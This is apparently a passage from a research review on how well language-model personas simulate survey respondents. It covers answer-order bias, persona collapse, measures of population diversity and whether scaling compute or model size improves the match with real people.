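Much of this result is explained by the measure, the Wasserstein distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the difference between two percentages. Suppose that 60% of a group would close shops on Sundays. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99.9% has the majority right but a distance of 0.40, while a model that gives it 45% has the majority wrong but a distance of only 0.15. Like the first model, Llama 3.3 70B was good at identifying the group's most common answer, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option. The ranking therefore doesn't mean that OLMo-2-7B had learned more about these groups. Lutz and colleagues also kept the answer options in a fixed order, which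 could have favoured some models over others.

Rewording a prompt within one format mattered less than changing the format. Each of Lutz and colleagues' templates had two phrasings, such as "You are" and "Act as", and the difference between them was always smaller than the effect of names or interviews. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that switching among three wordings of one demographic prompt changed a score for simulation quality by at most 13.3 percentage points, and in every comparison by less than changing the overall design of the simulated participant. But Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a prompt into the third person rescaled nearly all the persona effects in Qwen3.

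### Answer order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, without a persona. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers shuffled the answers while keeping the labels in alphabetical order, and recorded how often each model chose "A". With k options, an unbiased model would do so 1/k of the time, so

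A-bias = P(A) − 1/k.

Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was particularly strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in post-trained models as in base models.

Suppose a model chooses A 80% of the time, whatever A stands for. If A means that shops should close on Sundays, 80% of the simulated population is in favour. Swapping the options lowers that to 20%. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which looks like a divided public but reflects no opinion. Something like this happened with the base models. In the original order, the larger ones seemed to give more varied answers, but after averaging over the orders, models of every size spread their answers almost evenly across the options.

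Position bias shrinks the differences between values on a value questionnaire. If a persona picks the last option on a share b of the items, regardless of content, and answers the rest in character, each value's centred score is on average 1 − b times what it should be. With b = 0.5, half the contrast between tradition and hedonism disappears. Shuffling the options for every item, as Kovač and colleagues did, stops the bias from favouring one end of the scale but doesn't restore the contrast. The values keep their order on average, though noise can reverse it more easily.

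In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine models on questions from the World Values Survey, making ten kinds of change to the questions and answers. All nine models favoured the last answer option, rather than the first, to some degree.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared reordering the answer options with other prompt changes in four families of post-trained models, again without personas. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that produced the model's most common answer. On questions about opinions and values, consistency was 0.93 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.89 when they paraphrased the instructions, 0.77 when they changed the answer labels and 0.33 when they reordered the options.

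That last figure may overstate the problem. Reordering the answers also cut consistency to 0.49 on factual questions, where a model that can answer correctly should do so in any order, so some of the drop may come from how the researchers matched the answers after shuffling. Kamal and colleagues do not report their models' sizes, so their results can't show whether larger models are more consistent.

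### Are more capable models less sensitive to wording?

Ahnert and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on changes to the answer options, because their models answered as people who had been described to them. They used ten open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to simulate respondents to four American and German surveys of political attitudes. The options appeared in their original or reversed order, either as full text or with letters. The table shows how well the answers agreed across these four versions, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

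| Response format | Models of 1–3B | Models of 7–8B | Models of 32–70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely, then classifies its reply | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Model writes one valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| First token, valid options only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| First token, unrestricted | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The larger models were much steadier in most formats, but not with the unrestricted first-token method, which has been popular since Argyle and colleagues' work. The size groups are not perfectly matched, because the smallest contains no Qwen models.

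Agreement can increase even if the order of the options has just as much influence. As with factual questions, the same shift in log odds changes fewer answers when the probabilities start close to 0% or 100%, and larger models may give more extreme probabilities, as Llama 3.3 70B did in Lutz and colleagues' survey. Ahnert and colleagues also point out that perfect agreement may be undesirable, because a short description often doesn't determine how a real person would vote.

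Model size seems to help less with changes to the question itself. Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust, but every model remained sensitive to paraphrasing and to several changes made at once.

The evidence on the persona's own wording is mixed. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, the choice between two phrasings had a significant effect on four of five measures for OLMo-2-7B and on none for Llama 3.3 70B. But significance also depends on how noisy a model's scores are. Switching phrasings changed the count of marked words by 1.8 for Gemma 3 27B and 1.5 for OLMo-2-7B, yet only the change for OLMo-2-7B was significant.

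Llama 3.3 70B's portrayal of a group also clearly depended on how the prompt introduced that group. Using a name instead of a plain description removed about 14 marked words per group in the 70B model and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, though the larger model had more marked words to begin with.

In another comparison, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of a person's values with a PVQ-40 that the same model had filled in under that description, so the model had to infer the values from the ratings. In Llama 3 8B, the match between its value–behaviour correlations and the human ones fell from 0.51 to 0.18, while in Llama 3 70B it fell only from 0.63 to 0.61. OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters both performed well. However, the match for Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

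Research on other tasks also doesn't settle whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls with size within a model series. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the spread of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 in Llama 2 7B to 0.156 in the 70B version. In *SyPS* (2026), which measures sensitivity to social cues that invite flattery, a 70B model was the least sensitive, but 7B to 14B models differed widely. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details, such as a persona's name or favourite colour, significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, with Llama 3.1 70B among the models at the top of that range.

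No published study seems to have described the same people in several ways, given each version a value questionnaire, and repeated this across many sizes of one model family. Rozen and colleagues come closest. Across their four prompts that assigned some kind of persona, the gap in misfit between the best and worst prompts was 0.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 in the 70B version, and 0.21 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.10 in the larger. The gap was smaller in the larger model of each family, but the prompts contained different information and each family had only two sizes. Almost none of this work includes current frontier models.

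## How varied simulated populations are, and whether model size helps

A simulated population can be unrealistic even if every answer in it is believable. One cause is persona collapse, in which personas that differ in most respects give nearly the same answers.

A simulation can also get the totals for each question right while combining answers in ways that don't occur in the real population. Suppose half of a town goes to church and wants the shops closed, and the other half doesn't go and wants them open. If a simulation gets both percentages right but pairs the answers at random, a quarter of its personas will be churchgoers who want the shops open, and another quarter will be non-churchgoers who want them closed.

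### Measuring a cloud of answers

Testing one persona at a time misses both faults, so Xiao and colleagues measured whole populations. They treated each respondent's answers to a 44-item questionnaire as a point in 44-dimensional space. A population forms a cloud of these points, and the cloud's shape shows persona collapse.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person near them. "Near" means no further away than that person's k-th nearest real neighbour. If x is a real person, G the simulated population and r_k(x) the distance from x to the k-th nearest other person, then

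coverage = (number of people x with dist(x, G) ≤ r_k(x)) / (number of people).

Uniformity concerns how evenly the personas spread over the region they occupy. Pick some random positions in that region and an equal number of personas. Let U be the total distance from the positions to their nearest personas, and W the total distance from the chosen personas to their nearest fellows. The Hopkins statistic is

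H = U / (U + W).

H is about 0.5 when personas are scattered at random. It approaches 1 when they form tight clumps, because most random positions then fall in empty space while every persona has a close neighbour.

Complexity is the number of independent ways in which neighbouring personas differ. Along a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵈ. From the distances r₁ to r_k between a persona and its k nearest neighbours, Xiao and colleagues estimate

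d = −1 / (average of log(r_ℓ / r_k) for ℓ = 1 to k − 1).

The last measure applies to single questions. If p_c is the share of personas who choose option c, the effective number of answer options is

E = 1 / Σ p_c².

Suppose the shares for five options are 10%, 10%, 60%, 10% and 10%. The squared shares add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.40, so the population effectively uses 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 options. Five equal shares would give 5, and a unanimous answer would give 1.

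No single measure is enough to show how varied a simulated population is. In an artificial example, Xiao and colleagues placed points along one curve running through a cloud of human-like data. The points got a coverage score of 0.89, although they varied in only one dimension.

### Stronger obedience, less human variety

Xiao and colleagues gave eight post-trained models the same 1,144 personas. Each persona had 26 attributes, which ranged from age and country to hobbies and criminal record and included a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. They combined attributes freely and removed impossible people, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual ones. They then compared the models' answers to the 44-item personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 real Americans.

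In the table, adherence is the rank correlation between assigned levels and trait scores, and the gap is the distance in standard deviations between "high" and "low" personas. The last four models have extra training for role-play.

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Local dimensions | Effective options | Adherence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – | – |
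| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

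Adherence rises from 0.81 in Qwen3-4B to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B, while the gap grows from 4.2 to 13.7 standard deviations and coverage falls from 0.80 to 0.64. The larger model follows its assigned personas more closely, but its simulated population is less humanlike, and the two changes are connected.

Adherence measures only whether the groups score in the right order, with high-extraversion personas above neutral ones and neutral ones above low ones. A model can safely keep that order by pushing the high and low groups towards opposite ends of the scale and making everyone within a group alike. Two groups can be at most 4 points apart on this scale, so a gap of 13.7 standard deviations requires a standard deviation within the groups of no more than about 0.29 points. Personas told to be highly extraverted must therefore have had nearly the same extraversion score, whatever their age, job or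 hobbies. Real people whose scores fall between the groups then have no simulated person near them.

These models tend to lose variety as adherence improves, but the trade-off isn't mathematically necessary. Suppose real people with bell-shaped extraversion scores were sorted by score into equal thirds labelled low, neutral and high. The rank correlation between label and score would be 0.94, the same as Qwen3-32B's, but the gap between the low and high groups would be only about 4.1 within-group standard deviations. Qwen3-4B's gap also looks less extreme in this comparison than the usual label of "huge" suggests, since that label wasn't designed for groups selected by the trait itself.

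There is no clear trend with model size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, has the lowest coverage of the three Qwen3 models. Qwen3-32B uses slightly more of the answer scale than Qwen3-4B.

The larger model gave more varied answers to moral questions. Xiao and colleagues had the same personas rate 131 dilemmas on a five-point scale. Qwen3-32B used 1.83 effective options, compared with 1.20 for Qwen3-4B, whose personas all gave the same answer on 17 dilemmas. The task had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether the extra variety is realistic. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model, which looks like the opposite of exaggerated partisanship. However, the prompt told the model to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which may have led it to disregard the persona.

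The study included no proprietary frontier models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. It also included no base models, so it can't show how much of the collapse comes from post-training. The human reference was entirely American, while the personas came from several countries. Xiao and colleagues expect that a worldwide reference would be even harder to cover. But they didn't match the personas to the Americans' mix of traits, so some of the poor coverage may come from the choice of personas rather than how the model played them.

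### Fine-tuning, more personas and no reasoning

Training a model to play characters made its population narrower. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on characters from literature, chose the middle option on the personality questionnaire 83.7% of the time, and its coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16. The gap between its high and low personas also shrank, but so did its adherence, so the personas had become less distinct but no more individual.

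Qwen3-32B lost coverage in two steps, from 0.64 to 0.56 after similar training on characters and to 0.38 in HER-32B, which also had reinforcement learning. The second step raised the number of local dimensions, so reinforcement learning made the personas more varied in ways that took them further from real people. (CoSER-Qwen-32B is Xiao and colleagues' own approximation of HER-32B's intermediate stage, so the steps are not exact.)

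Measures of variety can mislead without a human reference, as MiniMax-M2-Her shows. It had the most local dimensions and an ideal Hopkins statistic, but only 6% coverage. When each persona introduced itself three times, differences between personas explained only 17% of the variation in style, and the rest was between introductions by the same persona.

Adding personas did not help either. Xiao and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 1,100 personas from each model. Coverage in the human data rose quickly with sample size, but the models' coverage rose little and their samples became more clumped. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports a related failure in which personas run as independent agents, each with its own memory and plans, cluster around the model's default response.

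Switching off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning left adherence and coverage unchanged and reduced the gap only from 13.7 to 12.2, so the model evidently produces stereotypes even without that reasoning.

### Personas matched to real people

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) ran a fairer test by basing each persona on a real person. They built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries. Each prompt gave the respondent's country, nine facts about their life and their answers to 21 questions about values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the same respondents had answered.

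Among real people, the persona attributes explained 19% of the variance in answers. Measured against the same human variance, they explained 62% in Gemini's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. Two people with the same profile often disagree for reasons the profile doesn't contain, and the models' answers mostly lacked that disagreement.

On some questions, the differences between personas were far too large. When asked whether children should learn obedience, both models showed more variance due to persona than the total variance in the human answers. In GPT-5-mini, two thirds of the predictable variation on this question came from one line of the prompt, about "doing what is told and following rules". On political interest, the differences were too small. Of the real respondents, 20% were "not at all interested", compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones.

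The models' exaggerated differences also spanned fewer dimensions than the differences among people. Suchecki and Florès calculated the effective number of dimensions in the 15 answers with the same formula as for effective options, replacing shares of respondents with shares of the total variation. They found 9.7 dimensions for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. If a model bases its answers to many questions on the same few values, those answers vary together.

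The order of the persona description may have strengthened the effect, because the values always came last, just before the question. Asking the same persona again did not restore the missing variation between individuals. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the persona left unexplained.

### When a richer description makes personas more alike

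*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer profiles make up for what short ones leave out. The researchers started with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. At every stage, the models answered the same questions about advertising, web design and lifestyle. The researchers then averaged each persona's final-layer activations over its answers and measured the distance between every pair of personas.

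| Model | Average distance, age and gender only | Average distance, all five attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

The richer personas were closer together in every model. Length alone doesn't explain this, because when Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept the attributes fixed and lengthened the description from 12 to 2,050 tokens, the distances in Qwen-72B fluctuated without steadily declining. The attributes seem to interfere with each other, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that an attribute loses most of its effect inside a full biography.

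The percentage fall is larger in the post-trained models, from which Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the collapse. But those models start with personas much further apart and end up about where the base models do, so the results are equally consistent with post-training that exaggerates simple personas and leaves rich ones roughly as they were.

The fall is no smaller in the larger models, at 55% and 59%, compared with 54% in Qwen3-8B. Raw distances depend on the number and scale of a model's activations, so the larger models' bigger distances don't show that their personas are more varied.

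These distances measure something different from coverage, because two personas can have very different activations and choose the same answer on a questionnaire, or have slightly different activations and choose opposite answers. The distances also have no human standard for comparison, so a population split into two caricatures could score higher than a realistic one. Xiao and colleagues compared personas' answers with those of real people, but they gave every persona the full set of attributes, so their study can't show whether a shorter description would have worked better.

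Their free-text task suggests that models given a long list of attributes state some far more often than others. In the self-introductions, the models stated the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. These figures come from a keyword search, which would miss class conveyed through a job or a neighbourhood.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested behaviour, using pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in human data. They checked whether the pairs furthest apart among people were also furthest apart in the models. On political questions, the correlation was 0.26 for Qwen3-8B and −0.12 for the post-trained Qwen-72B. On moral dilemmas, it was −0.07 and −0.29, respectively. Choosing only pairs that disagree strongly weakens the correlation, though it wouldn't normally turn a positive one negative. The larger model did worse on both,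 but the two models differ in more than size.

Some combinations of attributes separate personas more than others. In Qwen-72B, personas built from combinations that had worked well in a search, such as education with gender, were 15.8 apart on average, compared with 5.9 for combinations that had worked badly, which often involved income or political identity. The search partly rewarded separation, so the difference is probably smaller for attributes chosen in advance.

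### Larger and newer models

Tests of stronger models show some gains from capability, but no model yet reproduces human variety. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared six models with respondents to two American surveys, using 100 questions from each. Coverage records only whether a real person has a simulated neighbour. Their respondent coverage gap also reflects how far away the nearest one is:

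gap = (95th percentile of distances from each person to the nearest persona) / (95th percentile of distances from each person to the nearest other person).

A second sample of real people would score about 1. On the World Values Survey, the language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that drew each answer independently from the human percentages, like the faulty simulation of the churchgoing town, scored 1.16. A copula, a statistical model that also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions, scored 1.04. Unlike the language models, both of these programs had access to the answers of the people they were compared with, so their scores serve only as reference points.

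Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the four models with published weights, had the worst score of all six models on the World Values Survey and the best on the American National Election Studies. On both surveys, its personas stayed close to typical profiles, leaving unusual respondents without a match. On the election survey, some of Qwen3.5-9B's personas instead gave combinations of answers unlike any real respondent's. More reasoning, a full record of the persona's earlier answers, and stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all helped in some cases, enough to bring individual models' scores near or below the independent-draw program's, but none beat the copula.

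Newer models may even simulate less varied populations than older ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave 47 text-generating models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and 68 questions about their work. Answers from the 11 newest models, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had a median spread of 0.46 times the human standard deviation, compared with 0.56 for the 36 older ones. This comparison was exploratory, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models also ran with minimal reasoning, so the result may not hold in normal use.

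Most of the 47 models also gave answers that were too strongly correlated across questions. The average correlation between two questions was 0.22 among the real employees and 0.36 in the median model. A simulated employee who is enthusiastic about one thing at work is therefore more likely than a real one to be enthusiastic about other things too.

### Attempts to restore variety

*Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) reports that simulated consumers gave a narrow spread of answers, and that changing the model, the prompt or the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, did not fix this.

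Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė show that randomness can restore the spread of answers but make each simulated person's answers less coherent. They also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every point on the answer scale instead of writing text. When the researchers rounded each expected answer to the nearest point, the match with the human distributions was between 0.59 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Drawing the answers at random from the probabilities raised it to between 0.83 and 0.96. But the match with the human correlations fell in all 14 models, by more than half in seven, because each draw ignored the persona's other answers.

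Correcting the answers to each question so that the totals match human data helps only partly. In Kumagae and Kaneko's test on the World Values Survey, it lowered the models' coverage gaps to between 1.13 and 1.15, still well above the copula's 1.04.

A third approach changes who is in the population. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the program that creates the personas, over 500 rounds. The program first places 25 personas on dimensions such as budget or dietary preference, then writes a fuller description of each. Gemma 3 27B answered questionnaires as these personas, and the search kept the versions whose personas gave the most widely spread answers. On ten new questionnaires, the best programs beat every alternative, including personas based on American demographic statistics, on all six measures of diversity.

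Paglieri and colleagues report that their populations also matched human trait distributions better than the demographic personas did. This is encouraging because the search rewarded only diversity and used no human answers. But its goal was to include every kind of person, regardless of how common each kind is, so rare and extreme views will usually be overrepresented. Researchers can correct this by resampling the personas, but they need human data to know the right proportions.

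## Do simulated answers match people better as models scale up?

In most tests, simulated answers match people better as models scale up. Base models predict survey answers and many laboratory choices more accurately as their training compute grows, and larger post-trained models are better at estimating how a group will answer. The gains are less reliable for countries that rarely appear in English web text. On some tasks where people make choices instead of stating opinions, larger models match people no better than small ones.

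### Three tests of human fit

The most controlled evidence comes from Ziems and colleagues, who tested their 85 matched models and 35 released base models on three kinds of data.

The opinion data come from the World Values Survey. The prompt is a half-completed questionnaire. It might name Bangladesh as the region and then give the answers of a millennial woman who lives in a rural area, has a primary education and considers religion very important. The model predicts her answer to the next question, such as how important family is in her life.

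The data on behaviour came from Psych-101, a collection of records from psychology experiments. In one game, a person repeatedly presses one of four keys, and each press earns some points. The model reads the presses and points so far and predicts which key the person will press next.

The third dataset, Americans' Changing Lives, has followed the same people since 1986. The model might read how often someone talked to friends on the phone in 1989, 1994, 2001 and 2011, then predict the answer for 2019.

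Only the World Values Survey task resembles a persona prompt. The other two give the model a record of the person's past behavior, which is usually more informative than a demographic description.

On the opinion task, the error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between people's answers and the model's. If p_c is the share of people who choose option c and q_c is the probability the model gives it, then

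KL = Σ p_c · log(p_c / q_c).

A perfect match gives a divergence of zero. Suppose 60% of a town wants the shops closed on Sundays. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 87% has a divergence of 0.23, and one that gives it 94% has 0.49. The divergence is large when a model almost rules out an answer that many people choose. On the other two tasks, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did.

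### The scaling law

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. At 10²⁰ operations, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, and one with 500 million parameters can train on about 33 billion. The controlled suite from *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) contains models of different sizes at each compute budget, so researchers can follow the best trade-off as the budget grows without mistaking a poor balance of size and data for a lack of capability.

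Ziems and colleagues then fitted a line to the error at each compute budget C:

error = a − b · log₁₀(C)

Every tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by the same amount, b. The r² of the fit, which is the share of the variation in error that the line explains, was 0.85 for opinions, 0.97 for behaviour and 0.88 for the longitudinal study.

The behaviour figure is the best case, from a single experiment on when people try something new and when they stick with what has worked before. Across the 22 experiments that Ziems and colleagues rank, the median r² is 0.79, and the slope is not statistically significant in six.

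The improvement must come from compute, because nothing else differs between budgets. But the models are tiny by current standards. Training Llama 2 70B, one of the 35 released models, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, or 8,400 times the largest budget in the suite.

### Would 83 times the compute be enough for Myanmar?

For Myanmar, the slope was −0.25, and the best released model had an average divergence of 0.48. Ziems and colleagues estimate that divergence could approach zero with as little as 83 times more compute. They assume that divergence falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute, so eliminating a divergence of 0.48 would take 0.48 / 0.25 = 1.92 tenfold increases, and 10^1.92 is about 83.

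Scaling laws for language models often take a different form, a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute divides the error by a constant. If the exponent is 0.25, multiplying compute by k changes the error from 0.48 to 0.48 · k^(−0.25), and the forecast is very different.

| Increase in compute | Error on a straight line | Error on a power law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
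| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 100 times | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |

The straight line may fit well from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, but it has to bend before it reaches zero because a KL divergence is never negative. Under the power law, 83 times the compute would leave an error of 0.16. A model would have that error on the Sunday question if 84% of its answers were yes, compared with 60% of people's. That is a third of the present error, but the model would still be a poor substitute for a survey. Reaching 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute.

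The calculation also combines the slope from the small controlled models with the 0.48 from a released model, which was trained on different text and probably with far more compute. Long extrapolations do sometimes work. Ziems and colleagues cite a similar fit that predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, from runs 300 times smaller. But they present their own extrapolations as rough magnitudes, and 83 is best read as the most optimistic estimate. If the training text lacks some facts about people in Myanmar, more compute won't supply them, and the error will level off above zero.

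### Canada and Pakistan

Ziems and colleagues asked whether the general ability of the 35 released models predicts how well their answers match people's. They compared each model's overall benchmark score with its error in each country. The score explained 60% of the variation in error for Canada, 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

A low percentage means that a model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well it will do on Pakistan, though models may still improve there. For Myanmar, for example, compute explained 90% of the variation in error among the controlled models, while benchmark scores explained only 8% among the released ones. The controlled models were all trained on the same text, so those with more compute learned more from whatever it contained about Myanmar. Released models were trained on different texts, and material that raises a mathematics score need not mention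 Myanmar.

Ziems and colleagues tested this explanation by counting the names of large cities in a billion tokens of web text. Cities in Canada appeared 27,107 times, those in Pakistan 3,627 times and those in Myanmar 761 times. Across countries, the rank correlation between these counts and the share of variation explained by benchmarks was 0.8. But the table of counts has only eight countries, and Pakistan has the weakest link to benchmarks even though its cities appeared nearly five times as often as Myanmar's. Training text is a likely cause of the unequal gains, but city names are a crude measure of it.

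For Canada, how closely a model's answers matched people's correlated most strongly with its scores on common-sense benchmarks, such as choosing a plausible end to an everyday scene, and less strongly with its scores on programming and multi-step reasoning. A new model that is mainly better at code may therefore be only slightly better at simulating Canadians' answers.

Ziems and colleagues conclude that researchers who study well-represented populations should start investing in simulated surveys for uses such as pilot studies. They expect simulated surveys to become more reliable than human surveys in countries like Canada and China. Their results support using simulation for pilot studies much more than they support replacing human surveys. Even on India, where the released models came closest to people, the lowest average divergence was 0.23. The test also scores each question separately,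 so it would not detect the unrealistic combinations of answers that can accompany persona collapse.

### Behaviour that does not improve with scale

In about a third of the psychology experiments, Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to help. In one, error did not fall as compute increased. In seven others, lower error barely increased the number of correct predictions.

An experiment's subject doesn't predict how well it scales. The four that scaled best are all games of repeated choice among options with independent payoffs and fixed averages. The one that showed no improvement is also a game of repeated choice, but its payoffs are related, so a player can guess the value of an untried option from the others. People may make that guess with shortcuts that models don't share.

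Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion) on Psych-101 to check whether the models had merely failed to pick up the task from the prompt. They looked at five experiments where results had improved little with model size and two where they had improved strongly. In four of the first five, including a study of risk aversion, the largest model had no statistically significant advantage over the smallest in either family. Larger models did better on the other two experiments, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the weak scaling.

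Predictions for the fifth experiment, which studied differences in how much American psychology students discount later rewards, did improve after fine-tuning. Ziems and colleagues suspect that the original models were predicting the wrong population, which fine-tuning could correct. The other four results are harder to interpret. People's choices in these games may be partly random, which would limit the accuracy of a model of any size, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, which is small for a claim about scale.

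Forecasts of people's lives improve slowly with scale. The best released model, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65% of the answers in Americans' Changing Lives correctly. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining another five percentage points would require more than 1,000 times more compute, and that accuracy would never pass 77%. That ceiling seems to come from extending their straight line between error and accuracy to zero error. But a model with zero error would give every correct answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%. Their estimate of slow progress is therefore more credible than the 77% ceiling.

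### What happens with post-trained models

These results all come from base models, but researchers mostly use persona prompts with post-trained models. A scaling law for base models can't show whether better instruction-following in larger assistants outweighs the loss of variety in their answers.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested both kinds. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and risky choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes a group, and the 45 models predict what share of that group chose each answer. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U an equal split between the options, the score is

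S = 100 · (1 − distance(P, Q) / distance(P, U)).

For a yes-or-no question, the distance is the difference between the predicted and actual percentages. Suppose 80% of a group wants the shops closed. Predicting an equal split misses by 30 points. A model that predicts 68% misses by 12 points, which is 60% less, so it scores 60. A perfect prediction scores 100, and anything worse than an equal split scores below zero. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide the model's miss by the average miss of an equal split across the dataset, because using the miss on each question would mean dividing by zero whenever a group was evenly split.

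Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. Most models scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. These models are now old, but Bang, Kim and colleagues (*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, 2026) tested 16 models, up to GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, and also found that larger and higher-tier models matched people better. The match was weaker for populations that are underrepresented online.

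Within model families, the SimBench score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of parameter count, and it seemed to rise faster with size in post-trained models.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 15.9 | 19.8 |

Going from 32 to 72 billion parameters raised the score of the base version of Qwen2.5 by 1.1 points and that of the post-trained version by 3.9. Among small models, the advantage of post-training tended to disappear or reverse. The post-trained Qwen2.5 3B scored −12.0, which is worse than assuming an equal split among the answers.

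Hu and colleagues infer diminishing returns from the logarithmic trend. This follows almost by definition, since a constant gain for each tenfold increase in parameters means that each extra billion adds less. The results for post-trained Qwen2.5 hint that the gain per tenfold increase also shrinks. Its score rose 36 points between 3 and 32 billion parameters, roughly a tenfold increase, but between 32 and 72 billion the rate was only about 11 points per tenfold increase. Two steps in one model family can't establish this slowdown, and the smallest model may have done badly because it struggled to write sensible percentages.

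Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, while the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to reproduce quick human judgements.

General knowledge predicted SimBench scores better than mathematical skill did. Across eight models, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.48 with competition mathematics. This agrees with what Ziems and colleagues found for Canada, although eight models is a very small sample.

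### Estimating a group or answering as a member

Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked post-trained models to state percentages because post-trained models do better that way. The comparison between the two therefore includes a change of method. The post-trained models were also estimating how a group would answer, whereas a persona prompt asks a model to answer as one member of the group.

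*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models matched real groups much more closely on the General Social Survey, an American poll, when asked for a whole distribution of answers instead of single answers. On a scale where zero is a perfect match, the mismatch was 0.011 to 0.023 for distributions and 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers.

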